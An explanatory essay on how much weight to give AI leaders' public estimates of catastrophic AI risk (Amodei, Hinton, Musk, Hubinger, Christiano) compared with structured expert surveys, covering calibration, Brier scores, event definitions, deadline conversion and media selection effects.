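# How Much Weight to Give AI Leaders' Stated Risk Estimates Compared with Structured Expert Elicitation

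## Two kinds of risk estimate and the gap between them

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe come from two sources. Company heads and well-known researchers give figures in interviews or posts. Research groups put a prepared question to many people and publish a summary of the answers. The leaders' figures are often several times higher than the median answers the research groups report. A forecaster who wants a single estimate has to decide how much weight to give each source.

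Two leaders at the AI company Anthropic have given higher risk estimates than a structured survey of experts. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put a 25 percent chance on things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) centres on a remark by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend). He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gave an AI-caused global catastrophe a 2 percent chance by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

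These numbers describe different events. The interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for a speaker's probability that AI causes a disaster, and his answer specified no event or deadline. Axios explained the term as AI destroying humanity. Hubinger meant the death of every human by about 2036. LEAP's question was about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Even specialists blur these differences. The Forecasting Research Institute opens that same post by restating Amodei's figure as a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades, a time frame that does not appear in the Axios account.

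### Informal statements and structured elicitation

An *informal statement* is a risk estimate that someone gives in an interview, talk or post, with no set question, scoring or elicitation procedure. *Structured elicitation* is a planned procedure for collecting judgments, with defined questions, chosen respondents and a fixed way of combining their answers.

Health agencies often have to estimate how long patients will live after a trial has ended, and structured expert elicitation is one way to do this. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* (Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The organisers choose experts, write up the available evidence for them, define the exact quantity they want and train the experts in stating probabilities. Each expert then answers alone, so that nobody anchors on the first number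 spoken or defers to the most forceful person in the room. Most protocols then add a group discussion, and finally the organisers merge the answers into one distribution. Forsyth and colleagues also reviewed ten such exercises and found the reporting so thin that they judged current practice not fit for purpose.

Most estimates fall between a remark made on stage and a full elicitation protocol. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* describes a range of methods, from formal elicitation, which takes the most time and money, through semi-formal elicitation and "minimal assessment" to the judgment of one group or one expert. Even that last method requires a well-defined question, a review of the evidence and a written record of the reasoning, so a p(doom) given on stage does not meet the guidance's lowest standard.

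A prepared lecture is a little more structured than a stage remark. The speaker can define the outcome, set a date and give an argument that others can challenge, but still chooses the question and answers it alone. Surveys that fix the wording and collect many answers, but don't score respondents' accuracy, are more structured still. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among published AI researchers. Its 2023 edition included a question on the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent.

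A risk estimate depends on who answers as well as on how carefully the question is worded. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent before the event. The organisers had added a qualifier, offered ranges instead of a blank, and asked the question two years later. But the most likely reason for much of the tenfold difference from the AI researchers' estimate is that people who attend an evening event on AI risk are not a sample of AI researchers.

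### Calibration, and why one forecast can hardly be scored

The case for structured methods rests largely on *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10 percent chance and about 10 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 30 happen, the forecasts were too low. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

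The *Brier score* also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 10 percent scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Over ten such forecasts with one occurrence, the average is 0.09. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

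Now try it on one catastrophe. Suppose the true chance is 10 percent, that one forecaster says 10 and another says 2. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. The accurate forecaster's expected score is 0.09 and the other's is 0.0964, a tiny difference that shows up only on average. Nine times in ten the catastrophe does not happen, and the forecaster who said 2 percent gets the better score (0.0004 against 0.01), even though the true probability was five times higher. In the remaining case, if the event is extinction, nobody is left to score the forecasts. Harford (2026) makes this point in *The problem with P(doom)* about the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's standard remedy, which is to define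 the event, set a deadline and wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that for very rare events, a long record on other questions cannot stand in for the missing one. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of one in a hundred. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score, each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for F's record to have a 95 percent chance of beating G's.

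The figure of a trillion forecasts depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, though that is still far more than any person will make. The gap that matters here is also much wider than the one between F and G. Thirty or forty comparable events would usually be enough to distinguish a forecaster who rightly says 2 percent from one who wrongly says 25 percent. But there are no comparable events to check against. That would take a list of some forty technologies that might have killed a tenth of humanity, with a record of which ones did.

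### Medians, means and single voices

Group estimates raise a separate problem because the answers to a question like this are usually lopsided. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 5, 12 and 60 percent. The *median*, the middle answer when they are ranked, is 5 percent. The *mean*, the sum divided by five, is 16 percent. If the most worried person lowers their answer from 60 to 20 percent, the mean falls by half, to 8 percent, while the median stays at 5 percent.

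The real answers look much like that. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered the ESPAI question above, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A headline could fairly say that AI researchers put the risk at either 5 or 16 percent, and neither statistic is the correct one in general. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't reflect how extreme the others are. The mean gives full weight to every answer, including those from a worried minority and those that are careless or unserious.

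The gap between Amodei's 25 percent and the median of 5 percent is between one person's estimate and the middle of a group's, and many people in that group gave answers as high as his or higher. We can't tell from the number alone whether a well-known person's estimate is high because that person knows something or because reporters repeat high numbers.

### Three outcomes that people call doom

Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. These three outcomes need separate names.

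*Extinction* means that every human dies. *Existential catastrophe* means extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) includes irrecoverable collapse and some lasting dystopias in this category. *AI catastrophe*, the outcome in LEAP's question, means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, measured against the population when those five years began. At today's population, that is over 800 million deaths. The 10 percent threshold is a convention, and *Extinction of the human species* cites a rival proposal that sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage.

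An AI catastrophe and an existential catastrophe are different things, and either can happen without the other. An engineered plague that killed a billion people, after which the world recovered, would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. Permanent rule by machines that killed nobody would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI catastrophe. This distinction makes warnings about loss of control hard to classify. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That sounds like an existential catastrophe, but it may or may not involve mass death, and the warning includes no numerical estimate.

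Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. In the survey round that produced the 2 percent, LEAP's organisers also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave that a 62 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In a separate study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's feedback in between. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030, but the study's definition of "catastrophic" covers, for example, a million deaths or a $100 billion loss.

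| Event | Deadline | Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things go "really, really badly" | none | Amodei | 25% |
| All humans die | about 2036 | Hubinger | over 10% |
| Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | none | 1,321 AI researchers (ESPAI) | median 5% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | LEAP experts | median 2% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts | median 62% |

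Different definitions might explain most of the gap between Amodei's figure and the panels' estimates, since "really, really badly" could cover a great deal that falls short of 800 million deaths. They cannot explain the gap for Hubinger's figure, which puts AI-caused extinction at over 10 percent by 2036. If every human dies within a decade, more than 10 percent of people must die within some five-year stretch of it, so Hubinger's probability of AI catastrophe by 2036 must be at least as high. The median LEAP expert gave that broader event 2 percent, with 14 more years for it to happen, so matching the definitions makes the disagreement larger.

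### What evidential weight means

The *evidential weight* of a number is how far a forecaster should move an existing estimate toward it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 3 percent, and someone else gives 25 percent for the same event. A weight of zero leaves the forecaster's estimate at 3 percent, and a weight of one replaces it with 25 percent. With simple averaging, a weight of one tenth moves the estimate a tenth of the way, to 5.2 percent.

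An estimate can deserve no weight even when the forecaster has an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should change their mind in response, since skill with elections has no known bearing on aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of forecasts of extinction from AI. Their example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the alien prediction comes with no argument, while there are several arguments for AI risk that a forecaster can examine. But they are right that anyone who wants an estimate to be given weight has the burden of justifying it.

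Agreement can mislead in a similar way. Kauk put the ESPAI question to 241 AI language models and got a median of 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Anyone who counted these as 241 separate opinions would move their own estimate much closer to 10 percent. But Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published expert polls. If so, their answers add little information beyond those polls.

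How much weight a leader's stated estimate deserves also depends on what the forecaster has already heard. Amodei had given the 25 percent figure before the 2025 interview, as Axios noted at the time. Forecasters who had already taken the earlier remark into account had reason to change their own estimate only if the repeated figure was based on something new.

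## Turning a public remark into a comparable forecast

A panel's forecast specifies an event and a deadline because the organisers had to write both into the question. Leaders speaking in public often leave out one or both, and people who repeat the remark tend to supply the missing details themselves. Comparing a leader's figure with a panel's therefore requires checking what the leader originally said.

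### What to write down

A usable record of a remark has six entries:

1. the original words, from a recording, post or transcript where one exists, and the question that prompted them
2. the event
3. the deadline
4. any conditions, such as "if nobody slows down"
5. the date and the setting
6. whether the number is the speaker's own impression or already allows for what other people think

If the speaker left something out, the entry for it stays blank. A forecaster who needs a deadline for a calculation can assume one, but should keep the assumption out of the record. Otherwise it's easy to forget later whether the speaker or the forecaster supplied the date.

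The record should include the interviewer's question, because speakers often rely on it to define the event they are estimating. It should also include the date, because people change their minds, sometimes drastically. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years before. His remark appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), a page of quotations that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also lists Hendrycks at over 80 percent but gives no date, so a reader can't tell whether that is a new estimate or the one from 2023.

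The record should give the number in the form the speaker used. "More than 10 percent" is a floor and "10 to 20 percent" is a range, so reducing them to 10 and 15 percent loses information.

### Amodei: a percentage without a defined event

The best source for Amodei's 25 percent is Axios, since he gave the figure at the outlet's own summit in Washington on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, gave the 25 percent, and added a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome. He seems to have been dividing futures into two rough groups, and it's hard to say what separates them. The event entry can contain only his own phrase, and the entries for deadline, conditions and other people's views stay blank.

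He had been a little more specific in October 2023. The campaign group ControlAI, which keeps a dated collection of such quotations, quotes him as giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That specifies the scale of the harm but still gives no deadline. Scribner and Shendruk both still printed the older range in September 2026, without its date.

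The Forecasting Research Institute changed the meaning of the figure much more by restating it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Half of that change can be traced to the Axios report, whose gloss on p(doom) is close to "extinction". The institute added the deadline. The next sentence of its post gives the LEAP experts' figures for 2030 and 2050, so the two estimates look like competing answers to nearly the same question. This was probably a slip in a one-line summary, but writing precise forecasting questions is the institute's regular work, and readers should expect no more precision from a busy newsroom.

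Amodei would surely count the deaths of 800 million people as things going really badly. If so, his remark limits his probability of AI catastrophe to at most 25 percent, whatever the deadline, but sets no lower limit.

### Hinton: own impression and all-things-considered estimate

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies today's AI, has given several figures that look inconsistent. In August 2026 he told CNN that the number was between 10 and 20 percent, as Scribner reports. In 2024 he had said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but that he didn't say so because other people think it is less. (Even the date is uncertain. ControlAI gives June 2024, while Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give April.)

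Hinton's two numbers don't conflict if we treat them as different kinds of estimate. An *own impression* is what someone concludes from their own reading of the arguments and evidence, before allowing for informed people who disagree. An *all-things-considered estimate* is what they believe after allowing for that disagreement. Hinton's "more than 50 percent" is an own impression. His 10 to 20 percent seems to be an all-things-considered estimate, since he had explained that he held back from stating the higher number because others' estimates were lower.

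Someone who plans to adopt another person's number as it stands should want the all-things-considered estimate. Someone who plans to combine several people's numbers should want own impressions, because otherwise the opinions those people share get into the total more than once. Suppose Hinton's own impression is 50 percent, the people he defers to say 5 percent, and he settles on 15. With simple averaging, he has given his own view a weight of two ninths:

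(2/9) × 50 + (7/9) × 5 = 15

Suppose a forecaster averages Hinton's 15 percent with a survey median of 5 percent, weighting them equally, and gets 10 percent. Hinton had already marked his own impression down from 50 percent to 15, and the forecaster marked it down again, so that impression gets only one ninth of the weight. Giving it half the weight would have produced 27.5 percent. One ninth may be the right weight, but the forecaster should choose it deliberately.

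Retellings often drop the distinction between a speaker's personal estimate and the number they give in public. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" but omits the second half of the sentence, where he explains why he doesn't use that figure. The book accurately presents the figure as his personal estimate, but readers don't learn that he preferred to give a lower number in public.

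Bensinger and colleagues also cut the sentence there, but they quote another remark that is more useful because it has an event and a deadline. Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. He offered this as a reasonable thing to tell governments, so it is probably not his own impression.

Hinton also told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The record should include this remark as a note on the precision of both his own range and the lower estimates he allows for. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is far less worried, also calls any such number a wild guess, according to Scribner. If both are right, the difference between 10 percent and 20 percent matters little. But the speaker may still have grounds for saying 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent, because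 a person can have a poor idea of the exact risk and still have reason to think it isn't tiny.

### Musk and Hubinger: remarks with a deadline

In March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", and when Cruz asked for a timeframe, he said 5 to 10 years, according to ControlAI. This is Musk's most usable remark because the follow-up question gave it a deadline, somewhere between March 2030 and March 2035. The wording of the event is Cruz's, but Musk accepted it.

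Musk gave a range for the probability and another for the time, so the remark covers anything from 10 percent in ten years to 20 percent in five. He may also have meant that the robots, if they came at all, would come in 5 to 10 years, though the plainer reading is that the 10 to 20 percent applies to that period. A month earlier he had given a 20 percent chance of annihilation with no deadline. Later lists of p(doom) figures also omit the timeframe, which readers would need to compare his figure with a panel's. Axios lists Musk at up to 20 percent, Scribner lists him at around 20, and Shendruk lists him at 10 to 30.

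Evan Hubinger's figure comes from a post on X on 8 September 2026, which Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes at length. The event is that AI kills all humans, the deadline is "within the next decade", and the number is a floor of 10 percent. He wrote "I personally think", which separates his view from his employer's but doesn't show whether he had taken other people's estimates into account, so that entry stays blank. He stated no condition, though he added that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

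Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or about 2030, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave one, with a deadline of 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the two posts side by side, after an opening sentence about AI destroying humans "this decade". Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), published the next day, gave Coxon's deadline as a year. A week after the posts, Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later described his figure as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

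The error, in an article arguing that people should stop trusting these numbers, most likely came from confusing the two deadlines. It takes almost six years off Hubinger's forecast.

### Christiano: a coin flip with a condition

Every estimate without stated conditions depends on an unstated guess about how companies and governments will behave. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this complaint about p(doom) in general. One person might give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. Paul Christiano avoids this problem in his best-known estimate by stating its condition, but people who repeat the estimate often leave the condition out.

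Christiano gave the figure in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto. (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, dates the lecture to Monday, 9 November 2026, but Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, dates it to the Tuesday.) Wells quotes him at length. Christiano defined an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running the world as humans do now, with nobody, not even a president, able to stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in the process, so he treated mass death as a possible result of a takeover, not part of its definition. If developers build as fast as they can, he said, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hoped that governments would slow things down, and called the remaining risk "exceptionally high" without giving a number.

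Two months earlier, in a footnote to Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he had estimated the all-things-considered risk of losing control of AI, without that condition, at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He described these figures as a way to convey how big he thinks the problem is, not as the output of a precise or stable model.

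The coin flip and the 15 percent can both be right. Write *c* for the chance that developers do race as fast as they can, and *r* for the three-year risk if they don't. The overall risk is then

0.5*c* + *r*(1 − *c*)

If that is 0.15, *c* cannot be more than 0.3, even if a slower pace removes the risk entirely. So the two figures are consistent if Christiano thinks an all-out race is fairly unlikely. He may also have raised his overall estimate by November. Either way, anyone who quotes the coin flip as his p(doom) could be overstating it about threefold.

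On a podcast a week later, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano to put a figure on the risk of a takeover within the next 6 to 12 months. Christiano said that the risk for the coming year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is close to this but firmer. An estimate can be nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent and still be well below 10. The halfway point is 5.5 percent if we think in differences, or √(1 × 10), about 3.2 percent, if we think in ratios, as people often do with small probabilities. Christiano's September figure of 4 percent is already above the second of these. He does sound more worried in November, and he cites new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems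 had produced in about a month. But he didn't say that his estimate had more than doubled in two months, as the headline's figure would imply.

Some reports also wrongly credit Christiano with a 20 percent chance that within a year people will be "dead or enslaved". Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that in a post. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, quoted both men and attributed each quote correctly. Four days later Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, cited Dellinger's article as a source but presented Shlegeris's sentence as a continuation of Christiano's lecture. Wilkins also shortened the coin flip's three years to "the next year or so".

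Shlegeris's remark should be recorded separately. He gave a "maybe 20%" chance that, within one year, problems with misaligned AI will stop people from going about life normally. That includes death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war. This event is far broader than a takeover or an AI catastrophe, so readers can infer little from the 20 percent about how likely he thinks mass death is.

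Converting a takeover estimate into an estimate of mass death requires knowing what share of takeovers would kill a large part of humanity. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance of AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of one, which makes the share one half. If he would still give the same share, his 15 percent chance of takeover over three years implies about a 7.5 percent chance that most humans die. The threshold for an AI catastrophe is the death of only a tenth of humanity, so his estimate for that should be somewhat higher, unless the deaths come well after the takeover. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2030.

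### Moving a deadline

Hubinger's deadline is 2036 and a panel's may be 2050. The usual way to bridge the gap is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *h*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h* and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The probability *P* of a catastrophe within *T* years is then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

and, turned round,

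*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

For 10 percent in 10 years, *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent a year. Over 24 years, roughly the time from now to 2050, the same annual risk gives 1 − 0.9^(24/10), or about 22 percent. Multiplying 10 percent by 2.4 would give 24 percent, which is slightly too high because later years add risk only if humanity survives the earlier ones. The error grows with time, and after a century multiplication would give 100 percent, while the formula gives 65 percent.

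| Figure | Yearly risk | Over 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in 20 years (Hinton's advice to governments) | 0.53% | 12% |
| 10% in 10 years (Hubinger's floor, and the lowest reading of Musk) | 1.05% | 22% |
| 10% by the end of 2030 (Hubinger as Shendruk restated him) | 2.4% | 44% |
| 20% in 5 years (the highest reading of Musk) | 4.4% | 66% |

Three of the four rows start from "10 percent", but their results for 2050 range from 12 to 44 percent. Moving Hubinger's deadline to 2030 doubles the figure that a forecaster would compare with a panel's.

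The same formula converts LEAP's 2 percent by 2050 to about 0.8 percent over ten years. Hubinger's floor is about eleven times the panel's figure at 2050 and about twelve times at ten years. The choice of deadline therefore hardly changes the ratio between the two estimates, as long as both are converted with the same formula, though it matters a great deal to a forecaster who needs an actual probability for 2050.

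### Why constant risk is a doubtful assumption

A constant yearly risk suits hazards like asteroid strikes, where the danger is about the same every year. The speakers expect the danger from AI to change as AI does. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about future systems. On that view, the yearly risk is close to zero now and jumps when superintelligence arrives.

Christiano's figures are inconsistent with a constant annual risk. At 4 percent a year, the three-year risk would be 11.5 percent, but he said 15. If the second and third years carry equal risk, each must carry about 5.9 percent. According to Wells, he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk is "further out". But the annual risk can't keep rising for long without producing absurd results. Even the average rate behind his 15 percent, if it continued for 24 years, would give a 73 percent chance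 of losing control by 2050, and nothing he has said commits him to that.

The risk might also fall after a dangerous period, for example if someone builds superintelligence and it turns out to be controllable. Public alarm could also lower the risk. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argued in June 2025 that if p(doom) is really high, humanity will at some point unite to reduce it (quoted by ControlAI).

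A forecaster's estimate of the yearly risk should fall as safe years go by, even if nothing in the world changes, because each safe year is evidence that AI is not dangerous. Suppose you think there is one chance in five that advanced AI is very dangerous, with an even chance of catastrophe in any ten years, and four chances in five that it is safe. Your ten-year risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, the same as Hubinger's floor. But your 24-year risk is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^2.4), or about 16 percent, instead of the 22 percent you would get from a constant yearly risk, and it can never exceed 20 percent over any period.

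Forecasts that cover several deadlines show the same unevenness. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models about AI catastrophe and reported medians of 0.01 percent within a year, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. These figures imply a yearly risk that rises from 0.01 percent to nearly 0.3 percent in the 2030s and 2040s, then falls by half after 2050. Extending the one-year figure at a constant yearly risk would give about 0.25 percent by 2050, compared with the reported median of 6 percent.

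It is safer to start with a bound that needs no assumption about the yearly risk. A cumulative probability can't fall as the deadline moves later, so if Hubinger gives extinction more than 10 percent by 2036, he must give it more than 10 percent by 2050. The converted 22 percent is one scenario above that floor, and the forecaster can try others. A probability stated for a later deadline is a ceiling on the probability for an earlier one.

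### Which of the five remarks can be compared

The table compares each remark with a panel question about AI catastrophe by a set date. A dash means the remark, as reporters quote it, does not include that entry.

Musk's and Hubinger's remarks can serve as comparable forecasts, but only as lower bounds, because they cover extinction alone. Hinton's August figure can't, because it specifies neither an event nor a deadline, but his advice to governments would work as a lower bound, like Hubinger's post. Converting Christiano's coin-flip estimate would take too many extra numbers. His 15 percent estimate from September is a better starting point because it lacks only the share of takeovers that cause mass death.

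| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Allows for others' views? | Comparable with a panel forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | — | — | — | No; sets only a ceiling |
| Hinton, August 2026 | 10–20% | — | — | — | — (probably yes) | No |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10–20% | killer robots annihilate humanity | 2030 to 2035 | — | — | Yes, as a rough floor |
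| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | — | — | Yes, as a floor |
| Christiano, November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | November 2029 | developers build as fast as they can | — | Not without further estimates |

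## Allowing for who speaks and why

Even an accurately quoted risk estimate was published only because someone chose to state it and a reporter chose to print it. Both choices can depend on how high the estimate is, so published estimates may be higher than those most experts hold. Speakers may also have reasons to state a higher or lower number than they believe.

### Which experts reporters quote

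An invented example shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose 600 of 1,000 experts put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2 percent, 300 put it at 10 percent and 100 put it at 40 percent. The median is 2 percent and the mean is 8.2 percent. Now suppose reporters prefer alarming views. Compared with an expert who says 2 percent, they quote one who says 10 percent three times as often and one who says 40 percent ten times as often.

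| Estimate | Experts | Quotes per expert | Quotes | Share of all quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 1 | 600 | 24% |
| 10% | 300 | 3 | 900 | 36% |
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 40% |

The mean of the quoted numbers is (600 × 2 + 900 × 10 + 1,000 × 40) / 2,500, or about 20 percent. A reader who averages the quotes therefore gets a figure about two and a half times the experts' mean and ten times their median, even though nobody in this example exaggerated and every quote is accurate.

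A reader who knew how often reporters quote each group could correct the distortion by dividing the quotes in each row by the quotes per expert. But the real rates for AI researchers are unknown, and the corrected mean depends on them. Assuming rates of 1 to 2 to 5 instead of 1 to 3 to 10 would raise it from 8.2 percent to about 11 percent.

Selection matters less for people whom reporters would quote anyway. Axios would have wanted the chief executive of Anthropic at its summit whatever his risk estimate. Hubinger's post, however, made news because of his number. If he had written "about 1 percent", hardly anyone would have repeated it. His figure is good evidence of his own view, but not of what Anthropic's researchers think in general.

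People's views on AI risk also affect which jobs they take. Some who think AI is very dangerous go into safety research for that reason, while others refuse to work for an AI company. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

Selection would do little harm if the experts whom reporters favour were also the most accurate. Philip Tetlock tested whether they were in a study of political experts that ran for almost 20 years, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 subjects made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and each expert divided ten points among them (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Most deadlines were one to five years away.

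*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the number of forecasts at about 28,000, *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) at about 29,000, and the Journal of Accountancy at 82,361. The largest figure probably counts the probability for each of the three outcomes separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert Tetlock studied did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same. When experts were 90 percent sure of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time, Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Tetlock had no prizes or public rankings to encourage his subjects to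 do their best, and he had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part.

Experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did. Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who draw on many sources and qualify their claims "foxes". The foxes forecast better, but the hedgehogs got more media attention. Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces a passage from Tetlock's book reporting that experts who weighed both sides of an argument were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The second correlation is modest. Thinking style accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in prominence (0.28 squared), so plenty of prominent experts must have been careful thinkers. Tetlock thinks the cause runs both ways, since confident people are more quotable and may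 also seek more attention.

The results for the most dramatic forecasters were much worse. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* compares "doomsters", who made ten-year forecasts of very bad developments, with "boomsters", who forecast very good ones. The doomsters gave their scenarios a 70 percent chance, and 12 percent of them happened. The boomsters gave theirs 65 percent, and 15 percent happened.

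### How far the study applies to AI researchers

Reporters probably have much the same preferences when covering AI as when covering politics. Tetlock gives the example of a television producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects little change. A producer booking guests on AI faces a similar choice.

However, Tetlock's media finding is about overconfidence, and a high p(doom) isn't necessarily overconfident. The doomsters thought their bleak scenarios would probably happen, whereas Amodei, Musk and Hinton publicly estimate that catastrophe probably won't. An expert who dismisses the risk as practically zero could just as easily be overconfident. A forecaster who discounts famous pessimists because of Tetlock's work should therefore discount equally famous optimists too.

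The doomsters' error is not a sound correction factor for Amodei's 25 percent. Their stated odds were 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and the odds that matched how often the events happened were 0.12/0.88, or 0.136, about 17 times lower. Dividing the odds of Amodei's 25 percent by 17 gives about 2 percent, which matches LEAP's median for 2050 only by coincidence. Tetlock picked out the doomsters as people who exaggerated, and nobody has shown that Amodei belongs in such a group. There is also no reason to expect an error in forecasts of 70 percent about countries and markets to be the same size in a forecast of 25 percent about AI.

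A smaller follow-up bears more directly on whether specialists exaggerate the dangers of their own field. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or see their borders change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The nuclear experts overestimated the spread of weapons less than the non-experts did, and were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. The researchers had expected experts to overstate the risks, partly because a frightening subject makes its specialists more important. Expertise made no significant difference to accuracy on borders (0.097 against 0.092).

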